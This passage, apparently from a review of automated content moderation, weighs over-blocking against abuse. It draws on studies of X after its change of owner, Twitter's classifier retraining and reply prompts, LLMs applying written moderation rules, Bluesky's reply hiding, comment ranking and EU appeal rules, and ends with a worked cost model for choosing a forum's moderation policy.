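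Neither experiment provides much evidence about people whom abuse had already driven away. Nextdoor's trials enrolled members who were still visiting, and the extension went to heavy users, most of whom had answered an advertisement on Twitter. Both experiments also changed what people read, not what happened to their own posts, so they do not test for a chilling effect. They weaken the claim that hiding ordinary rudeness from bystanders produces more speech, but they have little bearing on the case for protecting the targets of attacks.

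*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews other field studies and reports that moderation can reduce harmful behaviour but may also change participation, and that the same measure can affect different users very differently.

### X after its change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022. He had promised fewer restrictions on speech, and much of the safety staff soon left. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate speech on the site from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected posts containing slurs during a few random five-minute periods each day, then kept those that Perspective scored at 0.7 or above for toxicity and low for sexual content.

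The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 percent higher after the purchase than before it, while the number of ordinary posts was 8 percent higher, so the ratio of hateful to ordinary posts rose by nearly 40 percent. Posts with a slur against transgender people rose most, by 260 percent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent, more than likes on ordinary posts by any of the paper's figures. The paper reports the rise for ordinary posts as 4 percent in one place and 24 percent in another, and its weekly averages imply 32 percent.

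The study used a toxicity filter to take its measurements, and the filter has the usual faults. When the researchers read 100 of the posts that passed both steps, 91 were clearly harmful. The other nine were mostly counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and pornography. The method also covers only English and open slurs, so it misses coded hate.

Hickey and colleagues do not claim that Musk's policies caused the increase. The increase began shortly before the purchase, perhaps because users expected looser rules. An American election followed soon after. The largest spike came in April 2023, set off by a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without the worst week, the increase was still 44 percent.

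X maintained that people were seeing less hate speech because its software showed such posts to fewer users. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* points out that both sides could be right. Outsiders can count hateful posts but not how often people saw them, and X has not shared the data. Likes are an imperfect but reasonable substitute for view counts, because posts with more likes also tended to have more views in 2023.

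The study suggests that abuse can grow when a platform relaxes its rules, but it doesn't measure whether transgender users, or anyone else, wrote less as a result, so it doesn't show that abuse silenced them. It does cite research showing that many environmental activists became less active after the purchase, and that other users moved to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. Some of them may have left because they disliked the new owner.

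### What users want removed

People's support for removing a post depends heavily on how bad it is. In American experiments published in 2024, Theocharis, two of his co-authors and Pradel showed 5,130 people a post about gay people, billionaires or a religious truck driver, and asked what the platform should do with it. About 11 percent wanted the platform to remove a post that was rude about gay people, and the figure was much the same for an intolerant post. When the post threatened violence, about 25 percent chose removal and another 27 percent wanted the account suspended. Support for moderation was lower when the post was about either of the other two targets. Democrats, who tend to favour moderation, were over-represented, so a balanced sample would probably have wanted even less removal.

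In the newer study, Theocharis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a single, much harsher post that called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. About 72 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, with national figures ranging from 56 percent in the United States to 82 percent in France. Only 7 percent wanted the platform to do nothing. In every country, people who put free speech ahead of preventing harm were less likely to want removal.

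The two results are reasonably consistent. There is wide support for removing dehumanising attacks but little, at least among Americans, for removing a post because it is rude. The standard definition of toxicity starts from rudeness, so a filter that removes everything toxic removes more than most of these people wanted. But a survey of the public mostly records the views of bystanders, so it can't settle how much protection the targets of abuse need before they will speak.

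### Why the two losses are hard to compare

Comments that people decide not to post leave no record, whatever the reason, and people who leave a site are missing from most later studies of it. Even with complete data, researchers would have to decide whether to count lost comments or lost people. If a filter discourages 1,000 people from writing one comment each, and abuse drives out ten people who would each have written 100, the discussion loses 1,000 comments either way, but the abuse also removes ten people altogether. If all ten are Muslim women on a small forum, their views may disappear with them.

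The studies also measure different things. Festic and colleagues recorded comfort, the Wikipedia study recorded edits, and the browser experiment recorded minutes and posts. These measures share no common unit, so the effects cannot be compared directly to tell whether filters or abuse silence more people.

Narrower comparisons are possible. Comparing editors after toxic and non-toxic comments suggests that direct abuse drives some people away. Comparing readers who see rude posts with readers who don't gives only weak evidence of silencing. On Facebook, comparing authors who were told of a removal with authors who weren't shows that notices affect later comments, but it doesn't show how many good comments the notices prevent.

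A better test would randomly assign many similar communities to a strict or a lenient filter and tell members which one they had. Researchers would then count the permitted comments from each group of members, including those who never wrote, as Oswald and colleagues did. Their study had only six communities, too few to separate the effect of a rule from chance differences between groups. A platform with thousands of forums could run a large enough test.

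## Ways to reduce over-blocking and what they cost

The quickest way to reduce over-blocking is to raise the filter's threshold, but this also lets more toxic text through. A better classifier can reduce both errors. The two remedies differ in their effect on AUC, which rises when the classifier improves but stays the same when only the threshold moves.

A site can also accept the same number of mistakes and make each one less harmful, for example by warning authors instead of deleting what they wrote.

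### Retraining a platform's classifier

Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to their training data and reduced the unevenness in false positives by about 30 percent. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, by Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter (2022), describes a test of a similar remedy on a model the company was using. The model scored tweets for abuse that Twitter considered too mild to remove. Twitter didn't recommend high-scoring tweets to people who didn't already follow the author.

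The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict which tweets the abuse model had wrongly flagged, then read through the 350 words that most strongly predicted a mistake. These included "gay", "Muslim", several reclaimed slurs, and "racist", which often appears in counter-speech. They also included "Republican", "feminist", "vote", "abortion" and "Palestine". This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it comes from a platform's own errors and nobody had chosen the political words in advance. But it doesn't give a false positive rate for any subject.

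The researchers added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the problem words to a training set of 515,000. They left the political and sexual words for later work. They measured the result with BPSN AUC, which is low for a word when harmless tweets containing it score about as high as abusive tweets without it. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated words fell by about a sixth, from 0.317 to 0.264. Results for some words got worse, and the researchers could not find out why.

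Overall AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.961, which could easily be chance. The main drawback was probably the labour. Twitter normally had five people label each tweet, which would mean about 230,000 judgments for a small and uneven gain.

### Giving a language model a written rule

Using an LLM seems to be an easier way to reduce over-blocking, because a site can tell it to allow jokes, quotations and mild swearing. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested how well four LLMs follow such rules. They wrote one rule against harsh wording, with exceptions for mild, incidental, joking or quoted words. They wrote another against hostile intent and a third against practical instructions for doing harm.

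To get correct answers without labelling every text by hand, they had another LLM, GPT-4.1, score each text on six features, such as offensive wording and approval of harm. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into a verdict under each rule. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the formulas' verdict 82 percent of the time for harsh wording, 84 percent for intent and 98 percent for instructions.

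The table shows some results for news comments from Civil Comments.

| Model | Correct verdicts on harsh wording | Harsh wording caught | Hostile intent caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 94% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 92% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 83% | 52% |

Under the harsh-wording rule, GPT-5.2 misclassified 37 percent of the comments but missed only 6 percent of the violations, so its false positive rate must have been at least 37 percent, even though the rule included exceptions. Under the intent rule, it missed two thirds of the violations.

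The models also had trouble telling the rules apart. One text asked how to kill a person and get away with it. Llama flagged it under both rules, although it expresses hostile intent and contains no instructions. In a set of real chatbot conversations, the models applied both rules correctly to only 6 to 17 percent of the texts that broke just one of the two. A site that rewrites its policy to allow heated argument therefore can't assume that its model will allow it.

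Part of this poor performance may come from the formulas, whose verdicts on harsh wording differed from people's nearly a fifth of the time. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. A fuller prompt may also work better than a short list of exceptions, as it did when Gligorić and colleagues tested GPT-4 on counter-speech.

Giving filters more context does not reliably reduce over-blocking either. Showing Claude Haiku the earlier comment worsened its bias in deep threads, and LLMs still did poorly on disputed cases when given each Reddit forum's rules. Extra context also makes every check slower and more expensive.

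### Asking authors to reconsider

Twitter tested a milder action in early 2021. When someone tried to post a reply that its software scored as offensive, a prompt showed them the text again and let them post, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial with 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt.

Users posted 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 made the reply less offensive, 60 left it just as offensive (often because the user had only put asterisks in a swear word) and three made it worse. Users in the group with prompts sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies. Users became more likely to ignore the prompt as they saw it more often.

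The total number of replies did not fall significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that prompts need not silence people. But the trial was not sensitive enough to show this. The average user in the test group wrote about 200 replies and saw only two prompts, which led to about one cancelled reply for every six users. That loss would be too small to detect given the ordinary variation between people.

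A better argument for prompts is that their mistakes do less harm. Before the trial, Twitter had five people judge each of 1,929 replies that met the conditions for a prompt, and the majority found 5 percent of them acceptable. If the software deleted 1,000 such replies, it would delete about 50 acceptable ones. If it prompted the writers instead, they would cancel only four or five of those 50, assuming that people who write acceptable replies cancel them no more often than others do. But about five in six of the offensive replies would still be posted, either unchanged or in a form just as bad.

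Talking to people after they post toxic comments has achieved less so far. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people who had recently posted toxic comments in seven Reddit communities to talk to an AI chatbot. The experiment involved 893 people and found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month.

### Hiding comments and letting readers choose

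In October 2025, the social network Bluesky began putting some replies behind an extra click if its software classed them as toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith. Replies from accounts the reader follows stay in view. According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report*, this keeps replies available "in case we get it wrong". The report also says daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79 percent. That fall is hard to interpret, because people can't report replies they haven't seen. It also doesn't measure how many harmless replies the software hid.

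Few people may see a comment if reading it takes an extra click. In Nextdoor's first trial, members could switch from filtered comments to all comments, but Grüning and Katsaros report that members did so less than 1 percent of the times the option appeared. Sites also tend to hide or demote posts without telling the author, who then has no reason to appeal.

A site may also be tempted to apply a milder penalty to more posts. Twitter's abuse model and Nextdoor's filters both dealt with posts that came close to breaking the rules without clearly doing so. If a site replaces 1,000 wrongful removals with 10,000 wrongful demotions, its users may be no better off.

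Filters that readers set themselves avoid part of this problem, because one reader's choice doesn't hide the comment from anyone else. heise online's *Bluesky* describes labels that let people hide or show material according to their own tolerance. Bluesky's users can also block accounts one at a time or through shared blocklists. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues, 2026) mapped this system across 34 million users.

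Personal settings suit people better than one shared threshold, although Kumar and colleagues' figures exaggerate the gain. But if users of other sites change their settings as rarely as Nextdoor's did, most people will still see only what the default allows. Shared blocklists also apply their compilers' mistakes to everyone who uses them. And filtering out an attack may spare the target from reading it, but the neighbours or colleagues the attacker wanted to reach still see it.

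### Ranking for quality

A site can also move good comments up instead of moving toxic ones down. In Jigsaw's experiment, *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, 460 American news readers looked at mock-ups of New York Times comment sections for a political opinion piece and a list of restaurants. Each reader saw ten comments per article, ranked either by the newspaper or by their scores for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

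On the political article, readers rated how informative the comments were at 2.13 out of 4 in the newspaper's order, 2.69 when ranked by constructiveness and 2.65 when ranked by curiosity. Readers also trusted the comments more under both rankings and expected a newcomer to meet less hostility. Some complained that the constructive comments were exhaustingly long.

Personal stories made the restaurant comments seem more informative but had no significant effect on the political comments, where some readers saw the stories as emotional or biased. A site that ranked political comments only by whether they contained reasons and questions might push down first-hand accounts of racism, which toxicity filters already tend to flag.

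Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger test around the 2024 American election. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. One ranking moved up posts that scored well for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another used the same scores but also moved down posts with insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and similar features. Three more rankings added or replaced posts.

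Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Hostility between parties fell significantly with the ranking that rewarded good qualities and penalised bad ones, but not with the one that only rewarded good ones. The difference between those two results could be due to chance. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

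These are small benefits, and neither experiment measured which harmless posts were ranked lower. A penalty for moral outrage could push down a post protesting racism as well as a rant about immigrants. Jigsaw's quality scores come from crowd workers' labels, so if the workers think some dialects sound less reasonable, the scores will probably reflect that. Jigsaw published an overall accuracy figure for each score, which can't reveal such a bias.

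### Reasons, appeals and published error rates

Better procedures can help people find and correct a filter's mistakes, though they can't prevent them. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a site that removes, hides or demotes a post to tell the author which rule it applied and why, and whether it used software to decide. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes a public database that has collected these explanations since September 2023.

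Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Small companies are exempt from both articles, but they still have to give users reasons for restricting their content.

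Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert in which Reddit users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. As with Facebook's removal notices, the drop in removals could reflect a chilling effect if the original removal was a mistake.

Appeals often restore a comment too late to matter, but large companies can afford them. The 165 million appeals in the EU over two years come to about 226,000 a day. If each appeal took two minutes, about 940 people working eight-hour shifts could decide them all, though some appeals would need much longer.

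In July 2026, York and McSherry set out eight recommendations for the EFF, some of which go further than European law. They want human moderators to decide every appeal promptly, after users have had a chance to explain the context. They also want companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them;
- disclose when and how they use it;
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in less widely supported languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones;
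- assess how their decisions affect human rights and publish the results;
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards.

The last two recommendations are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation or dictate platforms' design choices to favour particular speech.

Bluesky already follows part of this advice. Its *2025 Transparency Report Overview* says the company tells users which policy they broke and involves people in appeals. More detailed advice on LLMs may follow, since the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research to guide the whole industry.

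Keeping people in charge is probably the most expensive of the EFF's proposals, and it won't always produce better decisions. Meta reports that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, and Nextdoor's users flagged posts reporting racism, much as the software did. An audit by subject and language would show where people make better decisions than software.

Such an audit would also test premise 3 directly. To estimate a false positive rate of about 2 percent to within one percentage point, a platform would need to check roughly 750 acceptable comments. Doing this for each of 20 subjects in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 360,000 comments. The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates, but these are not broken down by subject.

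### How one forum might choose

Suppose a forum about immigration receives 10,000 comments a month and wants to stop personal attacks. Its moderators label a sample by hand to find out what share of comments in each score range are attacks. The members then agree on penalties of 6 for a missed attack, 4 for a wrongful removal and 1 for the time a moderator takes to check one comment.

The expected loss from leaving a comment up is 6 times the probability that it is an attack, and the expected loss from removing it is 4 times the probability that it is acceptable. Based on Twitter's results, the forum assumes that prompted authors will cancel or soften 17 percent of attacks and cancel 9 percent of acceptable comments.

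| Score | Comments | Attacks | Leave up | Prompt author | Moderator checks | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 8,500 | 1% | **0.06** | 0.41 | 1.00 | 3.96 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 800 | 15% | **0.90** | 1.05 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 500 | 45% | 2.70 | 2.44 | **1.00** | 2.20 |
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 85% | 5.10 | 4.29 | 1.00 | **0.60** |

The last four columns give the expected cost per comment, with the lowest cost in bold. The forum should leave up everything below 0.7, have moderators check comments between 0.7 and 0.9, and remove the rest automatically. The next table compares this policy with two that use only a threshold.

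| Policy | Missed attacks | Wrongful removals | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.7 | 205 | 305 | 0 | 2,450 |
| Remove above 0.9 | 430 | 30 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Check 0.7 to 0.9, remove above 0.9 | 205 | 30 | 500 | 1,850 |

These totals assume that the moderators never make mistakes. Having them check comments would still give a lower total than removing everything above 0.7 unless they were wrong about nearly a quarter of the comments they check. The choice also depends on what the members value. If they counted a missed attack as 20, because targets often leave for good, the moderators should also check the comments between 0.5 and 0.7, which would add 800 checks a month.

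The total cost can still hide an unfair pattern. Suppose 40 of the 200 comments above 0.9 contain the word "Muslim", and 20 of those 40 are acceptable. Having a moderator check all 40 would reduce the total cost only from 1,850 to 1,810, but would reduce wrongful removals from 30 to 10. The people who wrote those 20 acceptable comments would still have to wait for approval, unless the forum used a classifier that didn't raise a comment's score for mentioning Muslims.
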